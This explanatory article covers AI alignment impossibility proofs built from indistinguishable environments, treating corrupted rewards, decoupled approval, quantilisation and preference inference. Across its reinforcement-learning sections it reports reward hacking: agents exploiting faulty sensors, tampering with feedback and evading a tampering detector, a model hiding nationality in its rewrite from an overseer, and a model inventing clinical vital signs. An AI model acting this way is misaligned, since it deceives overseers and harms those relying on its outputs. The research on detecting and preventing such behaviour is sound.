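# Impossibility proofs in AI alignment from pairs of indistinguishable environments

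## How a pair of look-alike environments proves that something is impossible

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers, users or overseers want. Most work in the field proposes or tests methods, but a smaller body of work proves that no learning algorithm, overseer or test of a given kind can meet a given requirement. Many of these proofs use a pair of situations that look identical to whoever must choose but call for opposite choices. The chooser behaves the same way in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

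In these proofs, the *decision-maker* is whoever must choose based on the observations, which may be a learning program, an AI assistant or a human evaluator. The *environment* is everything outside the decision-maker that determines what it observes and how good its actions are. A *policy* is a rule for what to do after each history of observations. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions to measure how good they are. The true reward function is part of the environment, even if the decision-maker never sees it. *Regret* is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy for the actual environment.

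### Two buttons

Suppose a machine has two buttons and a screen. The screen displays a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. In one environment, the screen is accurate, and the true rewards are (1, 0). In the other, somebody has crossed the wires behind the screen, so the true rewards are (0, 1) but the display is the same. The decision-maker receives only the numbers on the screen.

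Let p be the probability that a policy presses the left button. If the screen is accurate, the best policy earns 1 and this one earns p on average, a regret of 1 − p. If the wires are crossed, this policy earns 1 − p and its regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1 whatever p is, so at least one is ½ or more. A policy's *worst-case regret*, its largest regret in any environment under consideration, therefore cannot fall below ½, and choosing by coin flip achieves exactly ½.

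Practice does not help, because after a hundred presses the decision-maker has seen the same display a hundred times. Its total regrets in the two environments add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

Expected regret can be much smaller than worst-case regret given a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned to the environments before anything is observed. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the screen is accurate can press left every time and expect a regret of only 0.01 per press. The worst-case regret of that policy is 1, twice that of the coin flip, which has an expected regret of ½ under any prior. The worst-case bound and the small expected regret are both correct, and which of them should guide a designer is a separate question. If the prior gives the two environments even odds, no policy can get its expected regret below ½. *TTSE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise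 their own rules, contains a short proof that a policy facing two equally likely hidden conditions, each with its own single successful action, succeeds at most half the time, with or without randomizing.

### The general recipe

The same argument works for any two environments that are *indistinguishable*, meaning that they produce the same probability distribution over everything the decision-maker can observe. A policy turns observations into actions, so its actions have the same distribution in both environments. If the decision-maker acts many times, this follows by induction. Its first action depends on no observation, so the observation that follows has the same distribution in both environments, hence so does the second action, and so on. If the regrets in the two environments sum to at least some number c for every policy, then every policy has a worst-case regret of at least c/2,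 because the larger of two numbers is at least their average.

The only creative step is finding a pair with a large c, and one way is to reverse the reward. Given an environment with true rewards r between 0 and 1 over T steps, we can build a *mirror environment* by replacing r with 1 − r and changing whatever else is needed to keep the observations the same. A policy that earns V in the original earns T − V in the mirror. Its regret is the best achievable total minus V in the original, and V minus the worst achievable total in the mirror, where both totals are measured in the original. These regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half that difference. The theorem on corrupted reward signals in reinforcement learning uses this reversal.

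Two environments that look the same cause no problem if one action is acceptable in both. Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that a policy that always acts acceptably exists if and only if, for every possible observation, all the environments that could produce it share at least one acceptable action. If no two of k look-alike environments share an acceptable action, the highest chance of success a policy can guarantee is 1/k, even if it randomizes. Partial overlap raises this figure. For example, with three environments whose acceptable actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, no action is acceptable in all three, but choosing one of the three actions at random succeeds two times in three. If the standard is lowered from "best" to "within a small margin of best", the same theorem applies to the larger sets of near-best actions.

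Extra information does help, and a small amount can be enough. For ten environments that each require a different action, a three-bit hint raises the best guaranteed success rate from one in ten to one in two, and a fourth bit makes success certain. Heng also ran the comparison on a large language model. In each task, three teams apply, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting, and the model has to name the version now in force. Given the full log, it solved 40 of 40 tasks. When Heng hid the last event, so that three histories fit the same log, it solved between 12 and 17 of 40, not significantly better than chance, whether it reasoned longer, consulted reviewers or took a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. The theorem makes any other outcome unlikely, so the experiment mainly checks that no clue leaked and that the tasks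 were easy for a model that had the facts.

Computer scientists have used this kind of proof for decades. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) counts more than a hundred such results about networks of cooperating programs and traces them all to the limits of what a single program can know locally. In its earliest example, from 1976, Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard asked whether two programs could share a resource fairly and never use it at the same time if they communicated only through one variable with two possible values. With so few values, some pair of situations must leave the variable and the first program's memory in the same state but require the first program to act differently. For instance, it must wait if the second program is using the resource, but must eventually go ahead if the second program is idle.

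Cremers and Hibbard first had to define precisely what "fair" and "making progress" meant, which earlier designers of working algorithms had never needed to do. Lynch recalls later trying with colleagues to prove that n programs need about n values to share a resource without locking any program out. The proof kept failing, but the reasons it failed pointed to the features a successful algorithm would need, and the group ended up with one that used only about n/2 values.

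### When the observations differ slightly

The *two-point bound*, also called Le Cam's method after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, is a version of the argument that drops the strong assumption that the two environments look exactly alike. It uses a measure of how far apart their observations are. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of observing x in environments A and B. The *total variation distance* t is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event, or equivalently half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x. It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a single observation is always enough to tell which environment is the real one. The overlap of the two distributions, the sum over x of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), is 1 − t.

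Suppose that losses are never negative and that for every action a the loss in A plus the loss in B is at least 2D. Let a(x) be the action that the policy takes on observing x. Then

Σ P(x)·L_A(a(x)) + Σ Q(x)·L_B(a(x)) ≥ Σ min(P(x), Q(x))·[L_A(a(x)) + L_B(a(x))] ≥ 2D(1 − t).

The left side is the sum of the two expected losses. The larger of them is at least half the sum, so the worst expected loss is at least D(1 − t). The same bound holds for randomized policies, since their expected losses are averages of those of deterministic policies.

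For the two buttons, the losses sum to 1, so D = ½, and t = 0 gives the earlier result. If we add a lamp that glows green with probability 0.55 when the screen is accurate and 0.45 when it is not, then t = 0.1 and the bound falls only slightly, from ½ to 0.9 × ½ = 0.45. A decision-maker who presses left on green and right otherwise has a regret of exactly 0.45 in both environments, so the bound cannot be improved.

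Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, derive the two-point bound from a broader theorem that also covers agents whose actions influence what they see next. This more general route makes the constant half as large. When actions influence observations, t is calculated from the distributions of the whole history of actions and observations, so it depends on the policy. Expected loss can be low even when rare disasters occur, so Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy*, bound probabilities instead. In their version, if t is at most 0.1 whatever the agent does, no algorithm can keep its loss below D with a probability above 55 per cent in both environments.

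### Four kinds of sameness

Proofs of this family use the word "indistinguishable" for rather different situations, and the way out depends on which one is meant.

Some pairs are *identical under every policy*. The two buttons without the lamp are one such pair. A less artificial case comes from traffic research, where analysts estimate crash risk from video of near misses, scoring each encounter by how many seconds separated the vehicles from a collision. In *Shape without scale*, Qi (2026) constructs two environments in which the true times differ by a factor of ¾ and a scaling error in the measurements cancels the difference exactly. The recordings have the same distribution, so no amount of footage can distinguish the environments, but the share of truly dangerous encounters is 1/36 in one and 4/81 in the other, 78 per cent higher. By the two-point bound with t = 0, any estimate of the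 share has a worst-case expected error of at least half the difference. Under Qi's assumptions, analysts can still learn from the footage how quickly encounters become rarer as they approach contact. That rate is *identifiable*, meaning that enough observations determine it uniquely, but the absolute risk is not. Estimating the absolute risk requires knowledge from outside the data, such as a calibration of the cameras.

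Other pairs are *identical until the decision-maker takes one particular action*. For example, the machine could have a third button that pays nothing but opens the case and exposes the wiring. Over a hundred presses, a policy that never uses this button still has a regret of at least 50 in one of the environments, while a policy that uses it once, at the start, has a regret of 1 in both. The bound of 50 therefore applies only to policies that never open the case, and a theorem that covers all policies has to assume that the revealing action is unavailable or has a large downside. If opening the case might permanently wreck the machine, the downside is large and much of the original difficulty returns.

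In a third group the environments are only *statistically close*, like the two buttons with the lamp, and more observations reduce the chance of error. The decision-maker errs 45 per cent of the time after one flash, about 16 per cent after a hundred, and less than once in a thousand after a thousand. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, applies the two-point bound to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. The feedback carries information only on a fraction α of the questions, and on those a given label has probability ½ + ε in one environment and ½ − ε in the other. After n queries the worst-case expected shortfall is at least (γ/4)·exp(−nακ), where γ measures how much is at stake and κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.17γ after a hundred queries and 0.004γ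 after a thousand.

In Gaikwad's description of the pair, however, the odds are those of a label favouring the *truly* better output, and the two environments disagree about which output that is. With only two outputs, the reversals cancel, so people prefer the same output equally often in both environments. A learner who sees only which output people preferred therefore cannot distinguish the environments under any policy, however much data it collects, and the decline with n disappears. The bound remains true as a lower limit but badly understates the problem.

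Finally, two environments may differ in observable ways but be *identical in the features that a decision rule uses*. Heng gives the case of software that lets a team of AI agents run at most 20 commands but records only whether any are left. It treats "ten left" and "one left" alike, so it cannot tell whether to allow a request for five more. Storing the number left fully solves the problem. Finding the smallest set of facts that a rule must use is computationally hard in general, but Heng describes a workable search for a sufficient set, which uses look-alike pairs to debug the rule. The search finds two states that the rule treats alike although they permit different actions, adds a fact that distinguishes them, and repeats until no such pair remains.

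### Impossibility by other means

Many impossibility theorems relevant to AI do not depend on missing information. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts several dozen impossibility theorems by mechanism into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's deduction category contains the proofs by self-reference. The model for these is Alan Turing's proof that no program can predict for every program whether it will ever stop. Given a supposed predictor, one builds a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The predictor fails even with the complete code as input, so another observation would be useless. Brcic and Yampolskiy also place here the result that no procedure can recognize in advance, for every possible program, whether it will harm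 people. Trade-off theorems concern criteria that conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions, even with full access to every ballot. A designer can avoid the conflict by giving up one of the conditions. Intractability results concern problems whose answer is determined by the data but takes too long to compute. Faster computers or good approximations may help with these problems, but they do nothing for someone facing the two buttons.

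The border between indistinguishability and induction is harder to draw. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat indistinguishability as a special case of induction. Induction is difficult because finite experience is consistent with many hypotheses, and in the special case even unlimited experience would not rule them out. By that standard, some of their entries look misplaced. They put the theorem on inferring a person's preferences from behaviour under indistinguishability, but they put the theorem on corrupted rewards under induction, alongside the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance averaged over all possible problems. The corrupted-reward proof also rests on a pair of environments that no amount of data can distinguish, so it fits the indistinguishability category at least as well.

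Philosophers knew this pattern before computer scientists did. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Nearly everyone expects it to be green, but that expectation must rest on something other than the emeralds already examined.

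The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also involves two possibilities that reward opposite choices. Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the possible loss is finite. Critics answer that the evidence does not rule out another god who rewards unbelief and punishes belief. If the stakes were finite, judging the second god less probable would be enough to settle the choice, just as a confident prior settles the case of the two buttons. But Pascal's stakes are infinite, and an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the difference in probability does not settle the choice.

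## When the reward signal may be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its policy to increase the total. The rewards come from a sensor, a scoring program or a person, all of which make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that learned to score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a house robot that discovers it can get the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

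The model has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes its current state correctly. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* C turns the true reward into the *observed reward*, C_s(R(s)), where the subscript lets the distortion vary by state. For the robot, C_shower(x) = 1 for every x, because the broken sensor shows 1 whatever the true reward is. In the kitchen the sensor works, so C_kitchen(x) = x. The agent sees only states and observed rewards, but its regret is measured in true reward.

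This corruption is a harder problem than ordinary sensor noise, which an agent can average out over many readings. The corruption is the same on every visit, so a robot that returns to the shower a thousand times gets a reading of 1 each time.

### The mirror proof

Suppose first that nothing is known about the corruption. The class of possible environments then contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards taken from equally spaced values between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any starting state and any number of steps t, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Their proof fills in the details of the reward reversal from the previous section.

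1. Take any environment μ with true reward R and corruption C. Build its mirror environment μ⁻ with the same states, actions and movements, but with true reward R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and corruption C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Because the permitted rewards are equally spaced from 0 to 1, 1 − r is permitted whenever r is, so the mirror belongs to the class too.
2. The observed reward in the mirror is C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in μ. The two environments are therefore indistinguishable, and any policy behaves the same way in both.
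3. As in the general argument, a policy that earns an expected total of G in μ over t steps earns t − G in the mirror, and its two regrets sum to M − m, where M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in μ. At least one of the regrets is therefore (M − m)/2 or more.
4. M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have in μ. If we choose μ to be the environment in which this difference is greatest, M − m equals the worst-case regret of the worst policy, and the theorem follows.

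Suppose the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen, where the robot bakes cakes, is worth 0.8. The sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In the mirror environment the sensor readings are the same, but the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.2. The shower reading is then correct, but in the kitchen the sensor shows 1 − x when the true reward is x. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower has an average regret of 0.8p in the first environment and 0.8(1 − p) in the second, so it cannot guarantee an average regret below 0.4.

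The paper summarizes the theorem as saying that no agent can outperform a random one, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Suppose there are a hundred actions, one leading to state A and the rest to state B. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, an agent that picks actions uniformly at random has a regret of 0.99 per step. An agent that flips a coin to choose which state to go to never has a regret above 0.5. The theorem limits the advantage of the best policy over the worst to a factor of two, but some policies, including some random ones, are still better than others within that limit.

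The theorem also needs a very permissive class. The mirror of a perfectly honest sensor is a sensor that shows 1 − x in every state, and few engineers would consider that a live possibility. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, since a class with every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They use it as a reason to state precisely what the connection is supposed to be. (The bound also applies to a machine that infers preferences from behaviour, with human irrationality in place of the faulty sensor.)

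### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee the sensor works in some *safe* states, such as the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. Assuming instead that observed and true reward never differ by much would exclude the boat and the shower, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

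They then make the agent's task easy in every other respect. The agent can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state. Good states are also common. For every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of ½ or more.

Two agents face this easy world. One maximizes expected *observed* reward, as standard reinforcement learning does. The other starts with a prior over environments, treats the readings as evidence and maximizes expected *true* reward. With n risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, close to the maximum of 1. The second agent can do this badly even though it gains nothing from a high reading that it believes to be false.

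The case of six risky states shows how. Both environments below produce the readings in the first row.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward, sensor accurate | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward, states 1 and 6 corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The agent that maximizes observed reward settles in state 6. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, it receives a true reward of 1/6 per step forever when it could have received 1 in state 1, a regret of 5/6. The agent that maximizes expected true reward also settles somewhere once it has visited every state, because further visits only repeat the same readings. If its prior gives little weight to corruption, it chooses state 6. A prior that gives corruption more weight might lead it to state 5, but another environment with the same readings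 has a true reward of 1/6 in state 5 and 1 in state 1. Whatever state the agent prefers, the proof constructs an environment with the same readings in which that state has a low true reward and the state with the lowest reading has the highest. Only a prior that leaves the agent with no single preferred state avoids this construction, and such priors are rare.

The damage to the second agent is a worst case. By definition, that agent has the lowest expected regret of any policy under its own prior. The environment where it does badly may be one to which it rightly assigned a low probability. The bad case is less contrived for the agent that maximizes observed reward, because that agent seeks out states with high readings, including inflated ones.

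Language models behave this way when given a faulty score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees one reward and the experimenters record another, hidden one. In one world, the agent should water tomatoes but can also just make them look watered. GPT-5-mini collected an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. When the experimenters trained smaller models directly on observed reward, the gap widened.

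Part of the gap may arise because the prompts did not state the goal. In a boat-race world, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that a different model reached without that instruction. Unlike the agents in the theorem, a language model has prior knowledge of tomatoes and boat races, which it can use to tell apart environments that the reward alone cannot distinguish.

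Corruption is much less harmful if it occurs at random times rather than in particular states. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) let an adversary replace each reward with any number, but only with a fixed probability ε below ½. Repeated visits to a state then help, since most readings are genuine and the learner can discard extreme ones. Their algorithm learns the value of each action almost as fast as it would from clean data, up to a remaining error of order √ε, and they prove that no algorithm can remove an error of that order.

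A pair of environments shows where the √ε comes from. Let ε be 0.01. In the first environment, the true reward is always 0, and the adversary shows a 10 whenever it can. In the second, the true reward is 10 about one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and the adversary shows a 0 whenever it can. The learner sees a 10 with probability 0.01 in both, but the true averages are 0 and about 0.1, which is √0.01.

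### Observing a state from somewhere else

The agents in the six-state example fail because they can learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a reading about a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives the reading, and some pairs of states may have no reading.

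Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be (0, 1) with no corruption, (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. A decoupled agent reads both rewards from both states. If it gets (0, 1) in each, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would make both sets of readings wrong and therefore both states corrupt.

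Two observation points are enough here only because they agree. If the agent had read (0, 1) in state 1 and (1, 0) in state 2, one of the states would have to be corrupt, and the agent could not tell which. The two possibilities would again be indistinguishable environments that require opposite behaviour. A third observation point would let the agent identify the corrupt state.

More generally, an agent can learn all the true rewards if each state s′ is observable either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. With readings from more than 2q states, at most q are wrong, so more than q are right. The correct readings all agree, so the most common reading is the true reward. A random walk eventually collects all these readings, because the agent can reach every state and each visit produces a reading about a random state.

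"Eventually" can mean a long time. The proof's upper bound on the expected number of steps is 4D·A^(2D)·S³, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the time needed to travel between the two most distant states. With 100 states, four actions and D = 10, the bound exceeds 10¹⁹ steps. The proof uses a random walk, and an agent that explored sensibly would be far quicker.

Under the same condition, the average regret of the agent that maximizes expected true reward falls to zero. This agent could lose almost everything in the six-state example, so its failure there came from the data. The proof compares the agent with a policy that first learns the true rewards and then applies a standard learning algorithm. That policy's average regret falls to zero in every environment. If the agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in an environment to which its prior gives positive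 probability, its expected regret would exceed the policy's, which is impossible because the agent minimizes expected regret.

Whether real data meet the condition depends on their source. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human conduct could meet it, because a story can describe a state from almost anywhere. They think careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory could also meet it.

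Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case. In one example, a robot in state 2 always perceives the person trying to stay there, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The person may prefer state 2, or may be trying to leave while the robot misperceives the action. Both explanations predict the same observations. A robot that considers faulty perception less likely stays in state 2 forever, which may be the opposite of what the person wants. If every source of information is corrupt in a consistent way, the original impossibility result applies in full again.

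A learner also has to use the extra data properly, and *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models do. A source reports the result of each round in a game with two options, exactly one of which pays. Partway through, the reports may flip, either because the payouts swapped or because the source began reporting the opposite of every result. Both cases produce the same history, character for character. Nik Khah then added one independently verified result, which is enough to tell the cases apart because, under the game's rules, a source that starts lying never stops.

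Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters recognized a lying source in 93 to 100 per cent of cases but were much worse at recognizing an honest one. When neither the payouts nor the source had changed, the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, still answered "lying" 38 per cent of the time. It made no mistakes in that situation when the prompt stated the answer, so it could follow the task. The models also often failed to act on a correct diagnosis. After identifying a source that inverted every result, the Qwen models still usually picked the option that source reported as the winner. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so current systems may do much better. The learnability proof, however, assumes a learner that draws every valid conclusion from its data.

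### Decoupling the question from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a training method for neural networks. A supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current state, taking long-term consequences into account. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training uses only that score.

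Suppose that carrying out a can tamper with the feedback by adding some amount c to whatever score comes back. Let δ(k) be the supervisor's honest score, π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k, and ∇log π(k) the change to the network that makes k more likely. The average update is then

E[(δ(k) + c)·∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)·∇log π(k)] + E[c]·E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The second factor is Σ π(k)·∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k), the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the factor is 0 and the tampering has no effect on average. In ordinary training a and k are the same action, so the term does not split, and the agent learns to repeat whatever inflated the score.

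In the experiments, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two movable blocks stored its feedback, so it could change that feedback by pushing them. Standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average true reward of only 1.0. An agent trained on approval for the action it had just taken tampered in 18 per cent and earned 13.4. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6 per cent and raised the reward to 13.7. An agent whose feedback was out of reach also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, so the remaining tampering was probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval, which removes the incentive to set up future tampering.

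Uesato and colleagues also tried using a trained detector to penalize tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and evaded the detector in many episodes. It tampered in 84 per cent of all episodes.

The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to the score for every question. If tampering could raise the score for some questions and not others, the added amount c would depend on the question k, and the cancellation would fail. Uesato and colleagues chose this restriction because the impossibility theorem rules out a method that works for all corruptions. The supervisor in their experiments was a network already trained on the true reward, which no real project would have.

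A later method from Google DeepMind shows how easily the independence can be lost. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximize only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. In one task, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from its own rewrite. The experimenters built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. The model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

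Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast with the score a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the task. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The model started using the hidden code again, because the frozen copy could read it too. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on how things turn out. Even then, MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it may reduce performance where the overseer fails to see the value of a good plan.

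Developers now often train language models against an automated judge, usually another language model, and can afford only a few trusted human labels to correct it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) asked which outputs those labels should cover. A judge that overrates one rare kind of output agrees with an accurate judge on nearly all typical outputs, so labels on typical outputs barely distinguish the two. Training against the flawed judge then makes the overrated kind common. They proposed *envelope sampling*, which labels outputs that the model might produce after training against the judge or a corrected version of it.

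They tested it on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, with a judge that rewarded notes for containing vital signs, whether or not anyone had measured them. Before training, 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training with a judge corrected on eight labelled typical notes, the rate rose to 19.8 per cent. When the eight notes came from the envelope instead, it fell to 1.0 per cent. The "trusted" labels came from a stronger language model because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

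In a second test, a model answered trivia questions from users who believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. After 256 labels on typical answers, the trained model was still wrong more than 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent after 256 envelope labels. Typical answers would eventually have been enough, but labelling every possible answer took more than 14,000 draws, compared with 450 from the envelope. The supporting theory assumes the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually cannot verify.

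### Choosing at random among good options

If no better data are available, an agent can still protect itself by optimizing less hard. Jessica Taylor's method, *quantilisation*, chooses at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them uniformly at random and stays there.

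Suppose the world is easy in the sense described above and has n states, all risky, of which at most q are corrupt. The list contains at least (1 − δ)n states. At worst, q of them are corrupt and give no true reward, while the others give at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ·(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)). This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/n), where it equals (1 − √(q/n))².

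With 2 corrupt states among 2,000, quantilisation has an average regret of at most about 0.06, while an agent that always picks the best-looking state can have a regret of 0.9995. With 2 among 6, as in the table above, the bound rises to 0.82, barely below the maximizers' 0.83. Quantilisation therefore works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. This is consistent with the six-state argument, which places the corrupt reading on the one state the agent is sure to choose, because an agent that chooses at random has no such state.

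The agent has to randomize over sources of reward. Common exploration methods randomize over actions instead, so when one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt one, an agent using these methods ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time.

Everitt and colleagues ran the comparison on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and either one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. All other tiles were worth 0.1. The baselines were Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run observed reward of each action, and a "softmax" variant that favours actions with higher estimates but doesn't always take the highest. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

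| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 throughout and spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better with two or four goal tiles, where its results are near the 0.6 and 0.72 that a uniform choice among the high-reading tiles would give. With one goal tile it should have averaged about 0.45 at every threshold, because no tile has a reading between 0.1 and 0.9 and all three thresholds select the same two tiles. The low figures for δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 must come from something other than the rule as defined. Results also varied widely between runs because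 each run settles on either a good tile or the worthless one, so quantilisation improves the average but does not protect an agent that draws the corrupt option.

Outside such grids, an agent can seldom collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version that chooses among whole policies, but its guarantee is weaker and it requires estimates for every possible fixed policy, which they call impractical. Robot developers use a related but less demanding method. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that generate many candidate actions and use a scoring model to select one. Selecting at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8 per cent without any selection. Most of the gain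 disappeared when the candidates' probabilities were too nearly equal, and no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilisation to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The comparison assumes that the heap is mostly sound, and it is an open question where such a trusted set of options would come from. Designers also have to decide how selective to make the agent. Making it more selective seems to improve performance until, perhaps suddenly, the agent fails. A quantilising agent also has no particular reason to build the same restraint into its successors.

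## Inferring what an irrational person wants

Without a reliable reward signal, a system could still learn what people want by watching what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain a person's recorded behaviour. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. Human mistakes are often systematic, so these methods misinterpret them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people commonly do. A program that attributed the student's late nights of work to a weakness for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys them, and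 delete the unfinished paper so that the student can write it again.

A program can't work out what people are trying to do without also working out how they go about it, as the host of the podcast AXRP (2020) told the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both, even for an observer who knows everything a person would ever do. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, a claim that is partly a theorem and partly a conjecture.

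### Planners and rewards

Suppose a woman loses a game of chess. She may be a poor player who wanted to win, or a good player who wanted to lose, perhaps to please a child, and made her mistakes look genuine. Her moves are the same in both cases, but an assistant that takes over her next game should try to win in the first case and lose in the second.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a policy π that gives one action for every state. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person's own planner turns her reward function into her behaviour, and it includes all her skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R.

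Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives proves this. The theorem also states that every planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. Behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward function at all and restricts the planner very little. The half-regret bound for corrupted rewards applies here too.

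A planner that ignores its input is hardly a description of a person. Lemma 6 lists it with two other *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing:

1. The *indifferent* planner p_π always returns π. Paired with a reward of zero everywhere, it gives p_π(0) = π.
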